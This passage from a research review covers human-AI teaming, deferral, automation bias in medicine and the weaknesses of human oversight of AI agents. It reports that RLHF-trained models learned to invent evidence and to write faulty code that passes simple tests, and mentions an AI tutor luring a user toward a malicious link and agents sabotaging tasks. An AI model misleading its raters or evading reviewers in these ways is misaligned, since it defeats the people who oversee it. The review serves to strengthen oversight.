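The complementarity region was 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have scored 77.8%. But the AI was least confident on items that people also got wrong. A low confidence threshold therefore sends people many questions that neither they nor the AI can answer, while a high one also sends them questions that only the AI gets right. The main routing method sent people nine of the 85 items in the complementarity region. The best single threshold, chosen in hindsight, would have scored only 69.5%.

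The AI's confidence was least useful for detecting deception. It was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. Yet people had the most to add in one of these deception tasks, SHADE-Arena, where they looked for sabotage by AI agents. The complementarity region there was 21.9% of the items, and routing captured none of it.

### Suggested answers and subtasks

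Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the items on which the AI was least confident. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from correct suggestions. Where the AI's main answer was right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, partly because raters adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of responses even when its main answer was wrong. Jain and colleagues checked for over-reliance by testing whether assistance lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong, and by that standard there was none here. However, accuracy on these items had little room to fall, since it was below 20% without help.

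The second method split each item into an average of about nine subtasks. GPT-5-mini answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and then combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows majority-vote accuracy on the same 122 items.

| Task | Items | People alone | AI alone | People and AI with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-search questions | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
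| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

Subtasks helped when a question could be split into separate facts to look up, but failed when the answer depended on how everything fitted together. The samples are small, but one transcript shows why subtasks failed on deception. In it, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten subtasks on matters such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

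The paper's introduction reports a gain of zero points on deception, but the detailed results are worse. Every final answer was wrong, although people working alone had been right on nine of the 17 items.

### Why the two studies reached different results

Routing cases to people helps only if they are better than the AI on those cases. In Jain and colleagues' study, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it had low confidence. But in Xu and colleagues' study, the majority vote of unassisted people was 2.5 points less accurate than the AI on its low-confidence items.

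The form of the questions probably explains part of this. Jain and colleagues' AI chose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", so when its confidence was low, its runs were almost evenly split and its verdict was not much better than chance. A person with a search engine can often do better than that. Many of Xu and colleagues' items had several options or required a written answer. Low confidence on those items often meant that the question was hard for everyone, and a non-expert is unlikely to solve an unfamiliar chemistry problem.

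The two studies' results are much closer on similar tasks. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on Xu and colleagues' web-search questions, and from 87.7% to 89.3% in the study by Jain and colleagues. The gain in Xu and colleagues' newer study was only three more correct answers out of 180, but it suggests that routing helps more with fact-checking than with most of the other tasks. Their test was also stricter, because they chose their thresholds on separate items.

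### Stronger models and safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 3,957 items from eight datasets related to AI safety. The tasks included detecting deception and deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan. A majority vote of three non-expert raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, and people were right and Gemini was wrong on 13.2%.

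These complementarity regions are larger than the 8.9% that Xu and colleagues found with a weaker model. But this isn't evidence that people have more to add as models improve, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which AI made many mistakes. The comparison with a second AI is better evidence of what people can add. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. People's errors were also less correlated with either model's (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60).

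Routing again captured little of this potential. On the 3,163 test items, following whichever party's answers were more consistent raised accuracy by 0.9 points over either model alone, a statistically significant gain. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of assistance, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two parties, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

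Shi and colleagues also tried using each question's content to determine who should answer it. In Xu and colleagues' study, people had been better at noticing emotional or social manipulation, while the AI had been better at spotting technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for a language model, which then assigned the questions. This method scored an average of 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

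One of their experiments tested something close to learning to defer. They trained a router on 794 questions to predict whether a person or Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was more likely to be right. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people. Compared with always using the human answer, it gained 36 correct answers from the AI but lost 23 from people, for a net gain of 13. It did better than either people or Qwen alone on two datasets, but not consistently on the rest. Only the router learned from how the human-AI team performed, so the experiment doesn't show whether training Qwen to specialise would have helped.

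Assistance sometimes made people less accurate on the items that the AI got wrong. One method showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, without its confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. When raters were given subtasks prepared by Gemini, their accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without them. Accuracy rose on the items that each model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 61.7% with Sonnet's answers, 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks and 62.5% without assistance.

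The subtasks left people less to do than the method intended. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Suggesting three answers instead of two didn't solve the problem of bad suggestions. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list rarely chose the right one (only 11% of the time on one deception dataset).

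Shi and colleagues can't show that assistance caused these differences, because they ran the conditions as separate studies and didn't establish that raters were randomly assigned. The comparison also depended on how they processed the answers. On one dataset, their software silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because of formatting, and fixing this removed most of the apparent advantage of subtasks.

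### Better evidence and expert raters

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that results depend on the form of assistance and on what people are checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave citations to people reviewing court cases. Reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster with the assistant. This supports Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence can help, although evidence slowed people down in their study. The citations may have saved time because reviewers had to search a fixed set of documents, not the whole web. However, the reviewers were checking legal documents, not an AI's output.

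Even experts can miss an AI's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI's assessment was wrong and 17% of the cases where it was right. So they usually kept their own ratings even when they missed the AI's mistake.

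## Automation bias and the failures a team score can hide

The experts who reviewed assessments of teaching videos missed more than half of the planted errors. A team's overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure because it also counts the cases where the AI was right and the person only had to agree. To find out whether people notice bad advice, researchers have to separately examine cases where the advice is known to be wrong.

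### How often people miss errors in AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

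| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But they never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

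AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 *Radiology* study that used a commercial AI product. Ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing.

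Where the AI had raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what automation bias predicts. A general reluctance to recall women in the second round would explain both this rise and part of the fall in sensitivity. The fall is large, but it is based on only ten readers and 14 cancers.

The AI's false alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. These readers rated the cases that the AI wrongly flagged as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

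A language model can also mislead doctors when consulting it is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases, with the option of viewing suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One group's suggestions had no errors, but the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the other's. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

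The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. The trial does show that the quality of ChatGPT's advice still mattered despite the course and participants' freedom to ignore the advice.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running programs, often ask their users for permission before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

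If only one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped checking. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent on a coding task. Partway through, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

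An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only six that it allowed, so the complementarity region was six commands out of 1,053. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the tester rejected would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures come from a company that was using them to justify replacing most permission prompts in its own product with the classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers have with their own code. But people often approved bad actions in an independent experiment too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants using three permission systems approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them. The highest figure came from people who had written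 their own permission policies. Those policies had already determined which actions would reach a prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that writing a policy made people more careless.

Approving individual actions is also only one way to supervise an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who lets an agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise it better than someone who clicks "approve" 50 times. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is ready to step in or has stopped paying attention.

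### How complementary training could help

Deferral withholds the AI's answer in some of the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. If the software passes a scan to a radiologist without showing a diagnosis, the radiologist has nothing to copy. The deferral loss described earlier suits systems that withhold answers this way, because the classifier's answers on deferred cases don't affect the loss.

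Deferral may also keep people attentive. If testers become less careful after dozens of prompts, they might answer more carefully when the system asks only about cases where they could help. This is a guess, and people might instead lose concentration if the system rarely asks them anything.

When an AI system advises a person, a team-aware loss can penalise confident errors more heavily. Suppose radiologists catch 20% of the errors that software makes with 95% confidence and 70% of those it makes with 55% confidence. Ten errors at 95% confidence then lead to eight wrong diagnoses, while ten at 55% lead to three. Ordinary training also penalises confident errors, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone would catch them. A loss that included these catch rates would make the model more cautious where radiologists catch the fewest errors. The team utility loss used by Bansal and colleagues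 is a cruder version, since it assumes a user who accepts every answer above a fixed level of confidence.

All of this depends on how people respond to a deferral or a hesitant answer. Simulations on recorded decisions assume that people decide deferred cases as they would have without any AI. Two experiments have tested that assumption.

### What people do when the AI defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI was right on about 97% of the photographs overall, and a deferral rule passed about 1% of them to people. Each participant judged 80 of these deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half.

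The researchers varied the message beside each photograph. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when the message said only that the AI had deferred. Across all the messages, people were less accurate when they saw the AI's prediction (57.8%) than when they didn't (60.2%).

Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how often people already agreed with the AI. Most people had already answered correctly on the photographs the AI got right, so there were fewer answers for its prediction to correct.

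The researchers suggest that people who were told about a deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people looked at the photographs. They also warn that the result may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

Telling people about a deferral had a harmful side effect in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians had to decide on a treatment for each condition.

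They handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". It still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would hide the prediction.

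| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden and deferral announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment withheld when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. A simulation that reused the clinicians' unaided answers would have predicted 62% accuracy under deferral rather than the observed 55%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

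When the AI gave no prediction, the clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have the condition, although those in the deferral group had to confirm before starting that they understood it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions, which could not happen in the wildlife experiment because each photograph had only one question. Missing a needed treatment for respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so a hospital might reasonably dislike this tradeoff even if overall accuracy were the same.

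Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed to handle deferral better. Their rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference.

Jabbour and colleagues simulated the deferral system in this experiment by using the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to make the system more realistic. A trained system would leave some wrong predictions on the screen, so a hospital could expect less benefit.

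### A higher score with fewer errors caught

Complementary training can also weaken human oversight while the team's score improves. In an invented example, a hospital's AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. Radiologists see its answers and make the final diagnoses. The developer then retrains the AI on the team's results. It still gets the same 900 scans right, but now presents its answers in a way that makes radiologists accept them more often.

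| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted (of 900) | 810 | 891 |
| AI errors fixed (of 100) | 50 | 10 |
| Correct final diagnoses (of 1,000) | 860 | 901 |

The team's accuracy rises from 86.0% to 90.1%, just above the AI's 90.0%. If the radiologists working alone are less accurate than the AI, the team has achieved complementarity. Yet the radiologists catch only a fifth as many of the AI's errors as before.

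The score rises because retraining gains 81 correct diagnoses where the AI was right and loses 40 where it was wrong. A loss function that counts every mistake equally will favour retraining. But if failing to fix an AI error does more than about twice as much harm as overruling a correct answer (81/40), the hospital was better off before. The difference in harm could easily be that large if the AI's errors are mostly missed bleeds.

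The retrained team also depends more on the AI staying accurate. Suppose a new scanner produces slightly different images, and the AI is now right on only 700 of 1,000 scans. If the radiologists accept and correct answers at the same rates as before, the original team would get 0.90 × 700 + 0.50 × 300 = 780 scans right, and the retrained team would get 0.99 × 700 + 0.10 × 300 = 723. With these rates, retraining improves the score only while the AI is right on more than about 82% of scans. The radiologists might notice the change and become more careful, but they would have to recover the habit of checking, which they had largely lost.

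This outcome can happen without anyone intending it. In tests by Xu and colleagues, suggested answers also raised people's accuracy mainly where the AI was right, and did not clearly help people correct the AI where it was wrong.

### Cases that nobody checks

With deferral, people may never see the AI's errors. If the hospital's software keeps 800 scans and is right on 98% of them, 16 errors reach patients without a radiologist having looked at the scans. If the new scanner raises the error rate on these scans from 2% to 5%, the number of errors rises to 40, but the radiologists' own work may look the same as before. A rejector that relies on the AI's confidence is especially likely to keep cases where the AI is confident but wrong, which are the errors people most need to catch.

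Coding agents have the same problem. The classifier Anthropic tested allowed about 11% of the planted dangerous commands. When it replaces permission prompts, users get no chance to stop the commands it wrongly allows. Users would have stopped very few of them in this experiment, but could stop more in settings where they are better reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

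A deferral system can also become outdated because the people change. Jain and colleagues found that their raters outgrew the AI's help with practice, and they call complementarity a "moving target". Suppose a rejector learned that radiologists are right on 80% of a certain kind of scan and the AI on 75%. If the radiologists later fall to 70%, the rejector will keep sending them scans that the AI would read more accurately. If they improve to 90% on scans that the AI handles, the system will have no data showing the improvement, because it no longer sends them those scans.

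### Loss of skill

Radiologists might get worse because they have come to depend on the AI. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In the colonoscopies the doctors still did without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 22.4% of the time, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced.

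This observational study of 1,443 examinations didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients, workload or other conditions at the centres may have changed over the same period. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to its alerts and looked less carefully without them, in which case they might recover after a few weeks without the AI. The study can't distinguish these explanations or show how long the effect lasts.

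Either explanation would matter for a team. A hospital that relies on its doctors to take over when the AI fails needs to know how well they work without it now, rather than before it arrived. The team's score with the AI running doesn't directly measure this.

### Training on people's approval

A loss that compares the team's final answer with the truth doesn't reward an AI for persuading people of something false. The risk of training a model to mislead people is greater in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the model can get a higher reward by making its mistakes harder for raters to notice.

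Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary training from human feedback. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward for answers came from models trained on human judgments, and the reward for programs came from an automatic check that stood in for a hurried human reviewer and approved any program that passed the two simplest tests.

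People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After the models were trained, people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' work, although they were hardly more accurate. People also approved more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the question-answering tests. The trained models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

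These results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was correct. The model being trained saw an extract too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions, so it could learn little except how to sound right.

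Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering tests with the full story and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy rose little above chance. However, they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or rerun the other two tests, one of which also used shortened inputs.

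The judgments that Wen and colleagues collected are still evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that people with little time may not notice, but they are poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues agree that the risk exists and say that training on the reactions of users, rather than paid raters, has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. Their rerun also suggests that letting both the reward model and the model in training see the story is a safeguard, because giving the right answer then became a good way to earn the reward.

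### Measures that expose hidden failures

The simplest measure is to report separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. In the 1,000-scan example, the radiologists went from accepting 90% of correct answers to accepting 99%, and from accepting 50% of wrong answers to accepting 90%. The rise in the team score from 86.0% to 90.1% hides that increase in accepted errors.

They are more useful with an unaided baseline, like the one Jain and colleagues used. If unaided radiologists would get 45 of the AI's 100 errors right, the original adviser did no harm on those scans and the retrained one did a lot of harm. If they would get only five right, the scans are hard to read, and radiologists do slightly better even with the retrained adviser than they would alone.

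When nobody knows the true answers to everyday cases, an organisation can plant errors and measure how many of them people catch, as Anthropic did by changing the text of a prompt. In a hospital, someone would have to reveal each planted error before it could affect a patient. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. A radiologist who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%.

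How busy or confident people are is a poor measure of whether they catch an AI's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on tasks with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

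Cases that the AI keeps need random audits. A person should read a sample without seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it could introduce automation bias into the audit. The sample also has to be large enough. If the AI is wrong on 2% of the scans it keeps, an audit of 100 has a 13% chance of finding no errors. If an audit of 300 finds none, the hospital can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below about 1%, provided the auditors don't miss errors too. Auditing only the scans where the AI is least confident would need fewer readings but would miss errors the AI made confidently.

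Testing people regularly without AI can reveal a loss of skill. It also gives the developer current information about what people can do, which is necessary for a rejector to keep sending them the right cases. The tests take time, and they should include the kinds of case that the AI normally handles, because people no longer practise those.

### Remedies for poor reliance

One way to reduce automation bias is to warn people when a particular piece of advice looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, a far higher error rate than a useful product would have.

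One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors and how much from making better use of correct advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. If most of the gain came from the light, other AI models were finding the errors and the doctors were responding to the light. That would still help patients, but it would fail if all the models made the same mistake, and the doctors would be no better at finding errors themselves.

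Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests that radiologists might first read each image unaided and record their impression. The record would also show whether radiologists who changed their minds after seeing the AI's answer had been right at first.

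The medical trials described earlier suggest that deciding first may have a drawback. Doctors in the kidney trial, who answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, resisted nearly all the bad advice but also much of the good. All the doctors with access to the AI answered first, so the trial can't show that the order caused either result. Everett and colleagues did compare the two orders, and the doctors who answered first scored slightly lower, but the comparison wasn't designed to test whether deciding first helps people catch errors.

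None of these experiments gave one group of people a model trained for complementarity and another group an ordinary model, then compared how many of the AI's errors each group caught. Jabbour and colleagues came closest by testing deferral with clinicians, but the researchers chose which predictions to hide. Their results can't show whether training a model to complement clinicians would make them better or worse at noticing its mistakes.

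## Arguments for replacing people and for keeping them

If doctors miss many of an AI's errors and reject much of its good advice, a hospital might do better to let the AI work alone. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA opinion article from August 2026, argues that letting AI work alone will soon be better for much cognitive work in medicine. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks, and maybe many, alone by 2030.

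Their case has three premises. The first is that AI already outperforms doctors at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. The second is that once the AI is better, adding a doctor makes the result worse. The third is that the gap will grow, because AI keeps improving while doctors who depend on it lose skill.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Their most prominent opponent, the American Medical Association (AMA), represents the doctors whose work AI might take over.

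### How far AI already outperforms doctors

Some of the evidence comes from treating patients. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care. But adjusting one drug is a narrow task, and most of the evidence on broader skills comes from simulations.

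A Microsoft study that *Science* published in October 2026 simulated diagnosis using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier Microsoft paper, introduced the format. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask for anything else. A separate language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked about it. The score covers both the final diagnosis and the cost of visits and tests. In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the tests that give the most information for their cost.

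In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The 2026 version partly addresses this objection by adding doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. The table lists its results, as reported by 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, under those of two other studies.

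| System and task | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, drawing out a patient's complaints (share rated favourably) | 97% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, right diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% | 15.9% |
| MAI-DxO, published cases | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with them |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

References narrowed the gap on the published cases by 14 points, to 47. But the doctors were generalists, and hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The simulated patient also answers every question clearly and never needs a physical examination. And because the journal chose difficult cases, the 83% doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would investigate a rare disease in someone with an ordinary cough. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the simulation did not establish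 any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

AI's lead was smaller in a Harvard-led study of 76 emergency cases. Reason reports that a preview of OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in 55.3% and 50%. The gap between o1 and the better doctor was nine cases. On written case studies, the same model had listed the right diagnosis 78% of the time, and doctors about 30%.

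John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects that some of the studies behind the JAMA article were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Whyte also cites research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. The physician Robert Wachter raised a similar problem, citing an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases less accurately from laypeople's descriptions than from prepared summaries.

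Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer this in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They say the Oxford participants were describing someone else's symptoms, and that one of them turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache". They prefer a study by Zeltzer of 461 visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients and made worse recommendations, although they had access to the AI's. This is better evidence than a simulation because the patients were real. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and better recommendations don't necessarily make patients healthier.

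Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, supports the last point with a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics. A language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it didn't reduce treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians using AI, not AI alone, so Emanuel could answer that the clinicians were the reason treatment failure didn't fall. Only a trial that includes an AI-alone group and measures patients' health could settle that, and current liability, regulatory and payment rules make such trials difficult.

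### Whether a doctor makes a better AI worse

The JAMA article claims that doctors lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are. It bases this on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams scored below the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans. At least 20 of the experiments in the meta-analysis were medical. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. That finding is weaker than it may seem, because a team that equals the AI also fails to outperform it.

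The article attributes the losses partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The article also points to chess, where the best teams of people and computers had fallen behind computers alone by 2017. Chess is a favourable example for replacement because both players see the whole board and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a doctor may have information about a patient that the software lacks.

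All this is good evidence that common ways of pairing doctors with AI work badly, but it doesn't rule out better ones. A team can always match the AI by keeping all its answers, so it scores lower only when people change more right answers than wrong ones. A different design can limit those changes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checkers were far less accurate than the AI, yet the team beat the AI because the fact-checkers decided only the cases where its confidence was low. Nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis instead gave a person the final say on every case.

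However, the gain from better training is limited by how many of the AI's errors people can correct. Suppose an AI reads 98 of 100 scans correctly and a radiologist would be right on one of the other two. Together they could get at most 99 right. If the radiologist catches that error but wrongly overrules two correct readings, they get 97, one fewer than the AI alone. As the AI improves, the people working with it have to be more selective about when they overrule it. Complementary training might help them do this, but no trial has yet shown that it does for doctors working with a strong modern model.

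### Whether the gap will keep widening

When critics say AI isn't ready, Emanuel replies that the article is about four years from now, and asks whether they doubt that AI will be far ahead of doctors by then. Given how fast diagnostic scores have risen since 2024, that prediction is reasonable for cases presented as text, but less so for everything else a doctor does. The article acknowledges that robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own, and that doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including some on cases with unusual features.

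The loss of skill is less certain, since the evidence for it comes largely from the observational colonoscopy study described earlier. Doctors also disagree about how much it would matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

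That example suggests that losing a skill does little harm if the new technology also handles the emergencies that once required it. A hospital whose diagnostic software fails overnight has no such backup unless it keeps a second system or doctors who still practice diagnosing without the software. The loss of skill also depends partly on how hospitals use AI. If doctors lose skill because the AI answers first every time, a hospital could have them read some cases unaided, which would slow the decline given in the JAMA article as a reason to replace them.

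### Responsibility and choices about values

Other arguments for keeping people would hold even if AI were more accurate. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that the doctor's lasting role is to take responsibility for the decision that follows. They say that someone who will have to face the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

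They add the condition that the doctor must still reason about the decision, so their argument does not support having a doctor sign whatever the software produces. Such a doctor can take the blame for mistakes but has no real part in preventing them.

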